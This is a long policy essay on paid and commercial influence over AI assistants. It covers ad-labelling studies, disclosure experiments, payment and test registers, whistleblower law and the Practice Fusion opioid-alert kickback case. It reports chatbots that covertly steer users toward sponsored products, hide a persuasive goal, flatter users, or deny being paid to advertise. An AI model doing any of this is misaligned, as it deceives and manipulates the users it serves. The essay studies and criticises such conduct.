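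Labelling ads is harder in conversation. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports a chatbot experiment in which at most four of the 58 people given a "Sponsored" link clicked it. About 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the ads, often telling it to stop. One complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. A disclosure rule should therefore cover how assistants answer when a user asks, "Did anyone pay for this?" OpenAI keeps most advertiser data out of the model's input, which protects the answers but leaves ChatGPT without the information it needs to reply. The company could have a separate system look up the payment and supply the reply.

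Companies also have a commercial reason to keep labels faint. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of where people prefer ads to appear, starts from the observation that labeling an ad inside an answer as sponsored may make it feel intrusive, even if it reads smoothly without the label.

### What a warning does to the advice

People can recognise an ad and still be swayed by it. Salvi and colleagues told one group in their book experiment that the chatbot would promote certain titles, and labelled those titles "Sponsored". Of this group, 55.5% still picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who got neither the warning nor the labels. The experiment was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so the warning and labels may have helped a little without the effect being detected. Even so, the rate stayed far above the 26.8% among people who used a neutral chatbot.

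The way the models persuaded people may partly explain this. They praised sponsored books lavishly, but people's choices were more closely associated with how the models treated the other books, which they described with caveats or in a few flat words. A label on the sponsored book doesn't show that the model is playing down the others. In some conversations, the model presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

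More detailed disclosure reduced a chatbot's influence in a political experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular policy and hide that it was doing so. The conversation moved people's attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third group saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points.

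The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, including those who had seen no label. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know it, but on this evidence that knowledge does little to protect them from persuasion. The quoted instructions, by contrast, gave people information they could not have guessed.

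An equivalent notice from a travel assistant might read, "We instruct this assistant to recommend our partner airlines even when another flight is cheaper." Few companies would want to publish that, and some would drop the instruction first. The evidence for shopping is thin, though. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied policy opinions in a single short conversation, and they warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. They also point out that the notice's accuracy depends on the company's honesty, so an auditor would have to compare the notice with the real instructions.

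Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a closer look at it. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when it was high suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was kept secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. People discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and may also have inflated their figures to offset the expected discount.

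This may not carry over to a language model. In the book experiment, the models described sponsored and unsponsored titles in much the same way whether or not the labels were there. The people who write the model's instructions resemble the advisers more closely than the model does. A product manager who has put "Sponsored" under every paid recommendation may find it easier to approve a pushier prompt.

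Disclosure works better when advisers can refuse the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers with this choice turned down the conflicted arrangement more often if they would otherwise have to disclose it. AI companies can also decline commissions. The best argument for disclosure may be that it deters companies from deals they would be embarrassed to explain, even if no users read the disclosures.

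### Influence with nothing to label

Some paid influence cannot be labelled because it is not confined to any specific part of an answer. Qiu and Mei give the example of a person who asks about retirement and gets an answer that gently favours actively managed funds over index funds. The answer names no firm and contains no false statement. If a fund manager had paid for that emphasis, a regulator could not identify which words to label, and the user would not know that an unpaid answer would have included a sentence about fees.

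If the company labelled the entire answer, the user would know that someone had paid but not what to discount. If the influence came from training, it might affect every answer on the subject, and a label on all of them would soon mean little. Advice about what to do next is just as hard to label. Qiu and Mei observe that "check reviews before buying" may be sensible guidance or a promotion for a review site.

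Investor pressure doesn't involve a sponsor. Nobody paid OpenAI for the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, so a rule on sponsored content would not have required any disclosure. To learn about this kind of influence, the public needs records of the company's deals and test results, kept separately from the assistant's answers.

### Putting payments on a public register

Article 39 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a searchable public archive of the ads they show. Each entry stays up until a year after the ad last ran. It lists the ad's content, the business behind it, the payer if that is someone else, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached, but not the price. Whether the duty covers ChatGPT depends on how EU law classifies the service.

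For the ads beside an assistant's answers, such an archive would work fairly well. If each entry also gave the broad topics of the conversations in which the ad had appeared, outsiders could look for ads next to health questions without sending ChatGPT 50,006 prompts, as SE Ranking did. The company could leave out very small counts to protect users' privacy. But entries can be incomplete. In December 2025 the European Commission found that X's archive left out the content of ads and the names of those who had paid for them. The archive would also probably never include a hotel's commission on bookings, because that isn't an ad.

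In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report almost everything of value they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, from meals to royalties. The law now also covers payments to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Since 2014, the government has published the reports in a database called Open Payments, which lists the recipient, company, amount, purpose and usually the related product. Recipients can dispute an entry before it appears.

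The register has let researchers outside the companies study the link between payments and prescriptions on a scale that hardly any of them could have managed before. DeJong and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, matched its entries to the prescriptions of about 280,000 doctors. Doctors who had accepted even one meal connected with a brand-name drug, typically worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often. For the blood pressure drug nebivolol, the odds of prescribing it were 1.7 times as high. This doesn't prove that the meals caused the prescriptions, since sales representatives may prefer to feed doctors who already like the product.

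It is less clear whether publication changes what doctors prescribe, and some of the best evidence comes from earlier state laws. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found small or negligible effects in Maine and West Virginia. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and found that prescriptions of statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics fell after the state's law took effect in 2009. Massachusetts restricted gifts to doctors at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to disclosure alone. Payments also remain large, with Open Payments recording more than $12 billion for 2023, most of it for research.

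Patients rarely consult the register. In a national survey published in 2017, Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the patients had recently seen a doctor who took industry money, but only 5% of respondents knew whether their own doctor did. The register's main users are researchers, journalists, employers, and prosecutors looking for kickbacks. An AI company's register would probably have the same readers, so its designers should write it for them.

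Such a register would have to cover any deal that could affect ranking, retrieval, tools, hidden instructions or training. Some invented entries show why the definition matters:

| Deal | Where it could act | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| A hotel chain pays 12% on bookings made through the assistant | Ranking of hotels, choice of booking tool | A jump in recommendations after the start date |
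| A retailer pays to have its catalogue searched | The pool of products the assistant can find | Rivals' products that never appear |
| The AI company pays a publisher for its articles | Training text and cited sources | More frequent use of the publisher's own product reviews |
| The assistant favours its owner's shop, and no money changes hands | Ranking, hidden instructions | A higher share for the owner's goods than in rival assistants |

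A register limited to incoming payments would miss the last two entries. The AI company pays the publisher, which may earn commissions from shops through its reviews, and the owner's shop involves no outside payment. It is better to define a reportable deal by the part of the system it can affect than by who pays whom.

Companies will object that commission rates are trade secrets and that publishing them could help sellers fix prices. That is a reasonable worry about exact rates, which a register could replace with broad bands, but a poor reason to hide that a deal exists. A bigger danger is that a company that wants to conceal a contract can simply not report it. Regulators could require the seller to file the same deal separately, then look for entries with no match. Even a complete register can show only that a company had a reason to favour someone, and testing is needed to find out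 whether it did.

### Registering tests before anyone knows the results

Medical researchers have learned to be wary of tests run by interested parties. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with independent ones. It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results. If half of the independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less well with their results.

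Sloppy methods don't seem to explain why company-sponsored drug studies tend to favor the sponsor's product. Cochrane found that sponsored studies did no worse than others on the usual checks for bias, and did better on blinding. Companies may put their money into drugs that are more likely to work. They can also compare their drug with a weak competitor in an otherwise well-run trial. An AI company testing its assistant for commercial influence could similarly choose questions that were unlikely to reveal it.

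One remedy is to make researchers name their main outcome publicly before they know the result. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had entered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

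In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome they had declared. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials could have looked like successes, not far from the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin are right not to claim that registration caused the fall. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had taken a direct part in most of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could reject one rival explanation, that the later trials tested treatments against stronger alternatives, because about the same share of trials in each period used a placebo. According to their list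 of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones first received funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so registration came too late to affect their original design. It could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end.

A low success rate is also fairly normal for big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so the early 57% may be the more unusual of the two figures.

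For assistants, the temptation runs the other way. A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, whereas an AI company wants to report that payment had none. Suppose payment does shift recommendations, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If the company runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one finds nothing significant is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

It can publish that one and forget the rest. Registration would oblige it to account for all five. An entry might read:

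> In the first week of March, we will send the current model 80,000 hotel requests, half of them with commission terms in the input. The main outcome is the share of recommendations that go to hotels paying commission. A shift of more than one percentage point is a breach. We will publish the result by 1 May, whatever it is.

An independent body should hold the exact requests in a sealed file until the test is over, because a company that knew them could tune the model to pass. The entry should also identify the model version, so that nobody can test one model and release another.

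Drug regulation shows how such a register can end up incomplete. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 41% had done so within the one-year deadline. A register of AI evaluations would need someone to follow up on missing results and a rule that counts them as failed tests.

Openness about methods also does not stop a sponsor from choosing a favourable question, so outsiders should choose the questions. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials and found that results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Famous trials tend to be successful ones, which inflates both figures. Still, a company could register a test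 in which the assistant has to list every flight in a neutral table, a format that nearly eliminated steering in Maier and colleagues' replication, and then truthfully report that the assistant passed.

A company could also run the test privately, adjust the model or the questions until the result looked good, and only then file its entry. The public register would look orderly, and outsiders could learn of the earlier runs only from the company's logs or from someone who had worked on those runs.

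## Bringing hidden evidence out of the company

Evidence of commercial pressure inside technology companies has mostly come from employees who spoke out, courts that made companies hand over documents, and researchers who measured a product from outside. These routes differ greatly in speed, in depth and in what they cost the people who use them:

| Case | Delay before the public learned | What came out | Who bore the cost |
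|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | 3 years and 8 months after the ranking change | Internal research and messages | Haugen, who risked a lawsuit |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Two days after ads began | An insider's judgement, without documents | Hitzig, who gave up her job |
| United States v. Google | More than four years after the 2019 emails | Emails and sworn testimony | The US government, through years of litigation |
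| Study of ads in ChatGPT | Six months after ads began | The ads that simulated users saw | Four researchers, who needed 127,000 conversations |

### Two employees who spoke out

The Wall Street Journal learned about Facebook's ranking formula from documents that Haugen, a product manager at Facebook from 2019 to 2021, had copied before she left. She took tens of thousands of pages. She also went to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and complained that Facebook had misled its investors.

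Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody and never attended a decision meeting with top executives. This would have been a serious objection if she had offered only her own testimony, but it hardly mattered for documents that other employees had written. Mark Zuckerberg also argued that making people angry for profit would be illogical, because advertisers do not want their ads beside angry posts. His argument addresses pressure from advertisers, but the documents on the ranking formula mostly showed pressure to increase comments and reshares.

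Haugen could collect so much because Facebook let its staff read most internal discussions. In October 2021 it made some discussion groups on safety and elections private. A large leak can therefore make the next one harder and stop employees from noticing problems outside their own team.

Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reports that she resigned on 9 February 2026, the day ads began in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times two days later. She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating what she called an unprecedented "archive of human candor". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains that she saw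 a serious risk of manipulation in using this archive for advertising. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that, because models are expensive to run, she did not object to all advertising.

Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's principles and later ones to depart from them, because ad revenue would give managers a reason to override their own rules. She did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise, so her essay is an informed prediction rather than evidence of a breach. OpenAI loosened its rule on ads near sensitive topics in April, which fits the prediction, but that rule concerned where ads appear and not what ChatGPT says.

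She proposed three remedies:

- Businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas.
- If OpenAI does carry ads, an independent body could have binding power over how it uses personal data. Hitzig cited German law, which gives workers seats on large companies' supervisory boards.
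- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. Her example was MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide who may use their health data.

The subsidy is the only one of the three that would remove the advertisers. Ads are still a small share of OpenAI's revenue, so replacing that income would be affordable now but harder each year that it grows. The other two would limit targeting, but would not stop a hotel chain from paying for recommendations that use no personal data. In a later update to its launch post, OpenAI (2026) repeated that answers "remain independent and unbiased" and that conversations stay private, but this doesn't address Hitzig's doubt that the principles would last.

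Speaking out can put an employee's money or job at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

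A resignation can also get lawmakers' attention quickly. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's departure was a major reason three senators began work on an AI safety bill in September. However, that researcher left over fears of losing control of AI, not over revenue.

### Whether the law protects a report about revenue

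Suppose an engineer at OpenAI discovers that the reward used to train ChatGPT includes ad clicks. Whether she can report this safely depends on which law she relies on:

| Law | Whom it protects | Whether it covers her report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Almost certainly not |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees, but not contractors | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company broke a law |
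| Federal securities law | People who report possible violations to the SEC | Only if the company may have misled investors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees and contractors, current or former | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company broke federal law |

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, protects reports of either a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The act defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, as mass casualties or huge property damage from a single incident. Including ad clicks in an assistant's training reward falls far short of that definition.

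The second ground does not help the engineer either. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks and how they manage them, so a false statement about advertising does not violate it. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act's narrow definition of a covered employee, which might in any case exclude an engineer who works on rewards.

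Her best protection is Section 1102.5, an older California law that SB 53 leaves in force. It protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency or a responsible person in the company. OpenAI tells the public that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If the company trained the model on ad clicks, that statement would probably be false, and the engineer could report a violation of federal and California laws against deceiving consumers. Without that statement, training for revenue might break no law, and her protection would be much weaker.

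If OpenAI then dismissed her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps in disputes like the one over the safety executive, where the two sides give different reasons for the dismissal. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size, but the employee can also sue for damages.

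Whistleblowers can also report securities violations to the SEC, as Haugen did. If a case results in penalties above $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so a false statement to them about how Claude earns money could be the basis for a report. But the whistleblower has to show that the statement would have mattered to investors, and investors might welcome commercial influence that increased an assistant's earnings.

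Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for employees of AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect workers who report "any violation of Federal law" in developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public health, public safety or national security. This is much broader than SB 53 and would include deceptive claims about advertising. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, but as of June 2026 Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action beyond referral to a committee. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of reaching a vote.

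Neither the California laws nor the Senate bill protects an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. EU rules protect disclosures to the press in some cases, such as when authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, and they cover breaches of consumer protection law. Such protection matters because press coverage often forces a company to respond, as it did in Kokotajlo's case.

A company can close some of these gaps itself. SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and share the reports with directors every quarter. OpenAI could accept reports about answer independence through the same channel at almost no cost. It could also promise in employment contracts that nobody will lose equity for taking such a report to the auditor or a regulator.

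### What lawsuits can reach

Lawsuits can uncover more than employees or auditors can, because each side must hand over relevant documents and senior managers must testify under oath. The Google emails about search targets became public through a lawsuit. Their writers had not chosen to release them, and no one was looking for them in a routine audit.

Evidence from lawsuits comes out slowly. The US government sued Google in October 2020, the trial began in September 2023, and the court ruled in August 2024. By then people had used the products for more than five years. AI companies replace their models several times a year, so a similar case about an assistant would mostly concern versions that were no longer available.

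Some evidence may also disappear. Google set its internal chats to delete after 24 hours unless employees changed the setting, and it let employees decide which chats to keep for the case. The judge criticised this practice but imposed no sanction. An AI company can avoid the problem by keeping launch discussions for a fixed period, whether or not anyone has sued.

A user who sues over suspected commercial bias in an assistant must generally describe a plausible wrong before an American court will allow access to the company's internal documents. Those documents may be the only way to learn about the wrong. Counterfactual tests, leaks and employee complaints can supply the facts needed to start a case. The user may also have to accept private arbitration, which produces no public court file.

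Documents can also reach the opposing lawyers without reaching the public. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023. About two years later, in January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give the newspaper's side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The lawyers must keep the conversations confidential.

### A right of access for researchers

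Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, so they need not rely on a leak or a lawsuit. Qualified researchers can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they need it to study systemic risks, which include risks to consumer protection. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

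The public-data route has produced studies but also many complaints about missing data. In 2025, researchers compared TikTok's research interface with records that users had donated and found that the interface lacked information on one in eight of the videos, including some advertisements. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome and left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it found that X had also obstructed access, partly by forbidding researchers to collect public data themselves.

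Access to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the DSA began to apply to the largest services. It could be far more useful here, because a vetted researcher might ask for the weekly share of a platform's recommendations that went to sellers paying commission and compare it with the dates of the sellers' contracts. But this right, like the DSA's ad archive, may not extend to ChatGPT.

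Without such a right, researchers usually have to treat the system as a black box. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) attributes this to legal limits and platforms' lack of cooperation. Researchers commonly use test accounts, or "sock puppets", and often conceal that the accounts are fake. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) examines how this deception can conflict with anti-fraud laws, even when researchers are trying to detect discrimination in advertising.

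### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss the largest study of this kind on an AI assistant, which they published in August with Ro Encarnación. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts representing users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

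That is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. SE Ranking found ads on about a quarter of its prompts in July, but all of its prompts were commercial questions, which probably explains much of the difference. Retailers and companies in the information sector supplied about 57% of the ads in the new study. The ads usually promoted a company rather than a product, and they were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised.

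Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads, whatever their race. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of receiving an ad by 0.98. This sounds small, but over a difference of $50,000 it becomes

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

If an account from a poorer area had a 4% chance of seeing an ad, an otherwise similar account from the richer area would have about a 1.5% chance. The published ratio is rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

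The study cannot explain the income gap. OpenAI's system may value the accounts differently, advertisers may have chosen audiences that happened to be poorer, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that affected the ads. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the bids, the targeting settings and the reasons the system rejected other ads. The accounts also had only the history researchers gave them, while a real user may have years of saved conversations.

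The study also did not test answer independence. It recorded which ads appeared, but the researchers could not remove an advertiser's payment and ask the same question again. ChatGPT could get a perfect result in this study and still favour companies that pay a commission. The study is mainly useful to an overseer as a baseline, because repeating the same prompts each year would show whether ads had become more frequent, less distinct or more concentrated on poorer users.

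### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies' strongest objection to outside access is privacy. An academic built the personality quiz that supplied Cambridge Analytica with Facebook data, so a university post does not guarantee good conduct. Conversations with an assistant are often more revealing than Facebook profiles, and removing names does not always conceal who wrote them.

Companies have also cited privacy to block research that posed little risk. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads shown to volunteers, citing its privacy order from the FTC. Two days later, an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but Facebook argued that the advertisers and other people whose information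 appeared had not.

Researchers can answer most questions about commercial influence without reading strangers' conversations. A researcher could write the analysis code, and the company could run it on its own computers and return only totals, leaving out very small groups. Someone would have to check that the company ran the code on complete data, and an auditor could do this with test accounts. When researchers do need to read conversations, they can use volunteers' records or work in a secure room where they cannot copy anything.

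Trade secrets deserve some protection too. A detailed description of the ad auction, for instance, could help advertisers manipulate it. If a request for internal data would expose confidential information, the DSA lets the platform ask a regulator to change the request, but the platform must propose another way to provide what the researchers need. It cannot refuse simply because the findings might hurt its business. An AI company could apply the same rule to its own contracts with researchers and let an independent body settle disputes over what is secret.

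## Banning payment for recommendations and punishing breaches

Evidence of paid influence protects users only if the company expects to lose more by taking the money than it gains. The closest precedent for punishing such a breach is the case of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company whose software American doctors used to keep patients' records. It took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to build alerts that steered doctors towards the opioid maker's drugs, and in January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million. Like the free version of ChatGPT, the software was free to its users and earned money from other businesses that wanted to reach them.

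### How an opioid maker bought an alert

The client referred to in the charges as "Pharma Co. X" was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue admitted in November 2020 that it had paid for the alert, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

By 2015 doctors had grown wary of opioids, and the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which sets out the charges, describes how Practice Fusion offered to help Purdue. Its staff calculated that an alert would bring Purdue between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra sales of extended-release opioids, which act over many hours and are highly addictive. They knew it was unlawful to sell an alert on that basis, so one employee wrote, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal," and they presented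 the forecast only in conversation.

Practice Fusion's staff also understood the difference between an ad and paid advice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, cites an internal email from April 2014 warning that using a sponsor's money to influence clinical decisions, unlike showing doctors a banner ad, had "legal implications". OpenAI's promise of answer independence depends on the same distinction.

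Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert, and its three opioid brands shared the cost equally. The company's director of electronic marketing, who was not a doctor, asked for a box that doctors could tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. The marketing team chose the pain questionnaire, and the director had to approve the rules for when the alert appeared. A doctor at each company signed off on the design. Both had read new federal guidelines that preferred other treatments for chronic pain, but the alert didn't follow them.

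From July 2016 the software prompted doctors to record a pain score. If a patient had scored at least four out of ten twice within three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire. It could then prompt the doctor for a treatment plan and show an alphabetical menu that listed long-acting opioids on equal terms with physical therapy and ordinary painkillers. The alert named no brand, but Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so Purdue would gain from almost any growth in that market. Qiu and Mei warn about this kind of framing, which an auditor who counted brand names would have missed.

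The contract would also have reassured an auditor, because it stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. But a summary of the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs. An auditor of an assistant should therefore read the emails about a commercial deal as well as the contract.

The alert appeared more than 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. Prosecutors alleged that it led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. The company admitted only that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The court papers do not show how similar the two groups of doctors were, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

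The two companies also presented a poster about the project at a public symposium. In the poster, they reported that doctors were completing more care plans and that the share of plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They did not report how many extended-release opioids the doctors had prescribed, which was the result Purdue had paid to change.

### Why certification missed it

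Federal programmes paid doctors to use certified record software, so Practice Fusion had to satisfy an outside certifier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* alleges that the company obtained certificates by falsely stating that its software could export standard summaries for all patients. After certification it disabled the export feature altogether. The company settled these claims without admitting them.

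Even an honestly obtained certificate would have given little protection against the opioid alert. The federal criteria required software to let doctors look up who had funded an alert, but a certifier who confirmed that this feature existed would not learn who had designed a particular alert, or why. Doctors were also using certified versions by 2014, two years before the alert appeared. A certificate for an assistant would have the same weakness if it covered the model but not the instructions and tools that an operator can add later.

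At a meeting in December 2016, one of Purdue's lawyers objected that the alert had not gone through proper legal review and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion then sent review documents that left out the alert's commercial purpose, and the alert ran for more than two more years.

The investigation of Practice Fusion began with certification. In March 2017 federal prosecutors in Vermont asked the company for documents in a civil investigation, according to Miliard's *Allscripts subsidiary Practice Fusion served with grand jury subpoena*. The same office was already pursuing a competitor, eClinicalWorks, over false certification. That case began with a whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*. By March 2019 a grand jury was also asking Practice Fusion about kickbacks.

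Practice Fusion resisted the investigation for most of that time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) records that the company repeatedly told investigators it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit the documents it handed over. Prosecutors wrote in November 2018 that they did not consider the company cooperative, and then carried out part of the investigation in secret. The company began to cooperate only after prosecutors said they were ready to bring charges. Open Payments would not have exposed the deal, because it lists payments to doctors and hospitals, not to software companies.

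### What the Anti-Kickback Statute forbids

The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer, give, ask for or receive anything of value in return for recommending a product, or arranging for someone to order it, if a federal health programme may pay for any part of it. Prosecutors need not show that the recommendation was false or that it harmed a patient. Many US courts hold that a payment is illegal if even one of its purposes was to produce such orders. Purdue's chairman admitted that one purpose of the alert was to increase opioid sales.

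The law therefore treats a paid recommendation as wrong in itself, much as Lange treats a fiduciary's conflict of interest. The reason, according to ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*, is that treatment should depend on what patients need, not on what others in the health system stand to earn. The article adds that paid alerts, unlike advertisements, conceal that anyone has paid for them.

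The statute would not reach most of the advice people seek from assistants, because it applies only where federal health money is involved. It could apply if a drug company paid an AI company to have its assistant recommend a prescription drug covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, but not if a hotel chain, a laptop maker or a seller of vitamins paid for recommendations of its own products. Other laws on assistants mainly punish deception, so liability usually depends on what the company told its users.

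Federal money also explains the size of the penalty. If a kickback led to a prescription, billing the government for the drug counts as a false claim, and the government can recover up to three times its loss. Whistleblowers can bring such cases themselves and keep part of the proceeds. When someone overpays for a hotel room because of a hidden commission, no party comparable to the government has a large loss to recover.

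### Large settlements and repeat offences

Drug companies have paid far larger sums than Practice Fusion, often for off-label promotion, which means marketing a drug for uses that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion in 2009, GlaxoSmithKline $3 billion in 2012 and Johnson & Johnson $2.2 billion in 2013. These settlements also covered other conduct, such as kickbacks to doctors.

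Sales of three of GlaxoSmithKline's drugs came to about $28 billion over the years in question, according to figures in the New York Times' *Glaxo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion in Fraud Settlement* (Thomas and Schmidt, 2012). The $3 billion fine was about 11% of that. Many of those sales would have happened without illegal promotion, so the comparison doesn't prove that the company profited from breaking the law. But if the promotion raised sales by a quarter, a fine of that size might not cancel the gain.

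The government usually combined these payments with a corporate integrity agreement, a contract that typically lasts five years. The company must train its staff, report problems to the health department's inspector general, and hire an outside reviewer to check activities such as sales visits and payments to doctors. The inspector general can reject the company's choice of reviewer, but the company still chooses and pays the reviewer, which was also a weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits.

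Purdue's record suggests that such an agreement may not be enough. In May 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction. It and three executives agreed to pay about $635 million, and Purdue signed a five-year integrity agreement. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to another conspiracy, which ran from May 2007 until at least 2017. It had continued to market opioids to more than 100 providers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting them to illegal use. Starting in 2009, while the integrity agreement was in force, it had also paid two doctors to prescribe its drugs.

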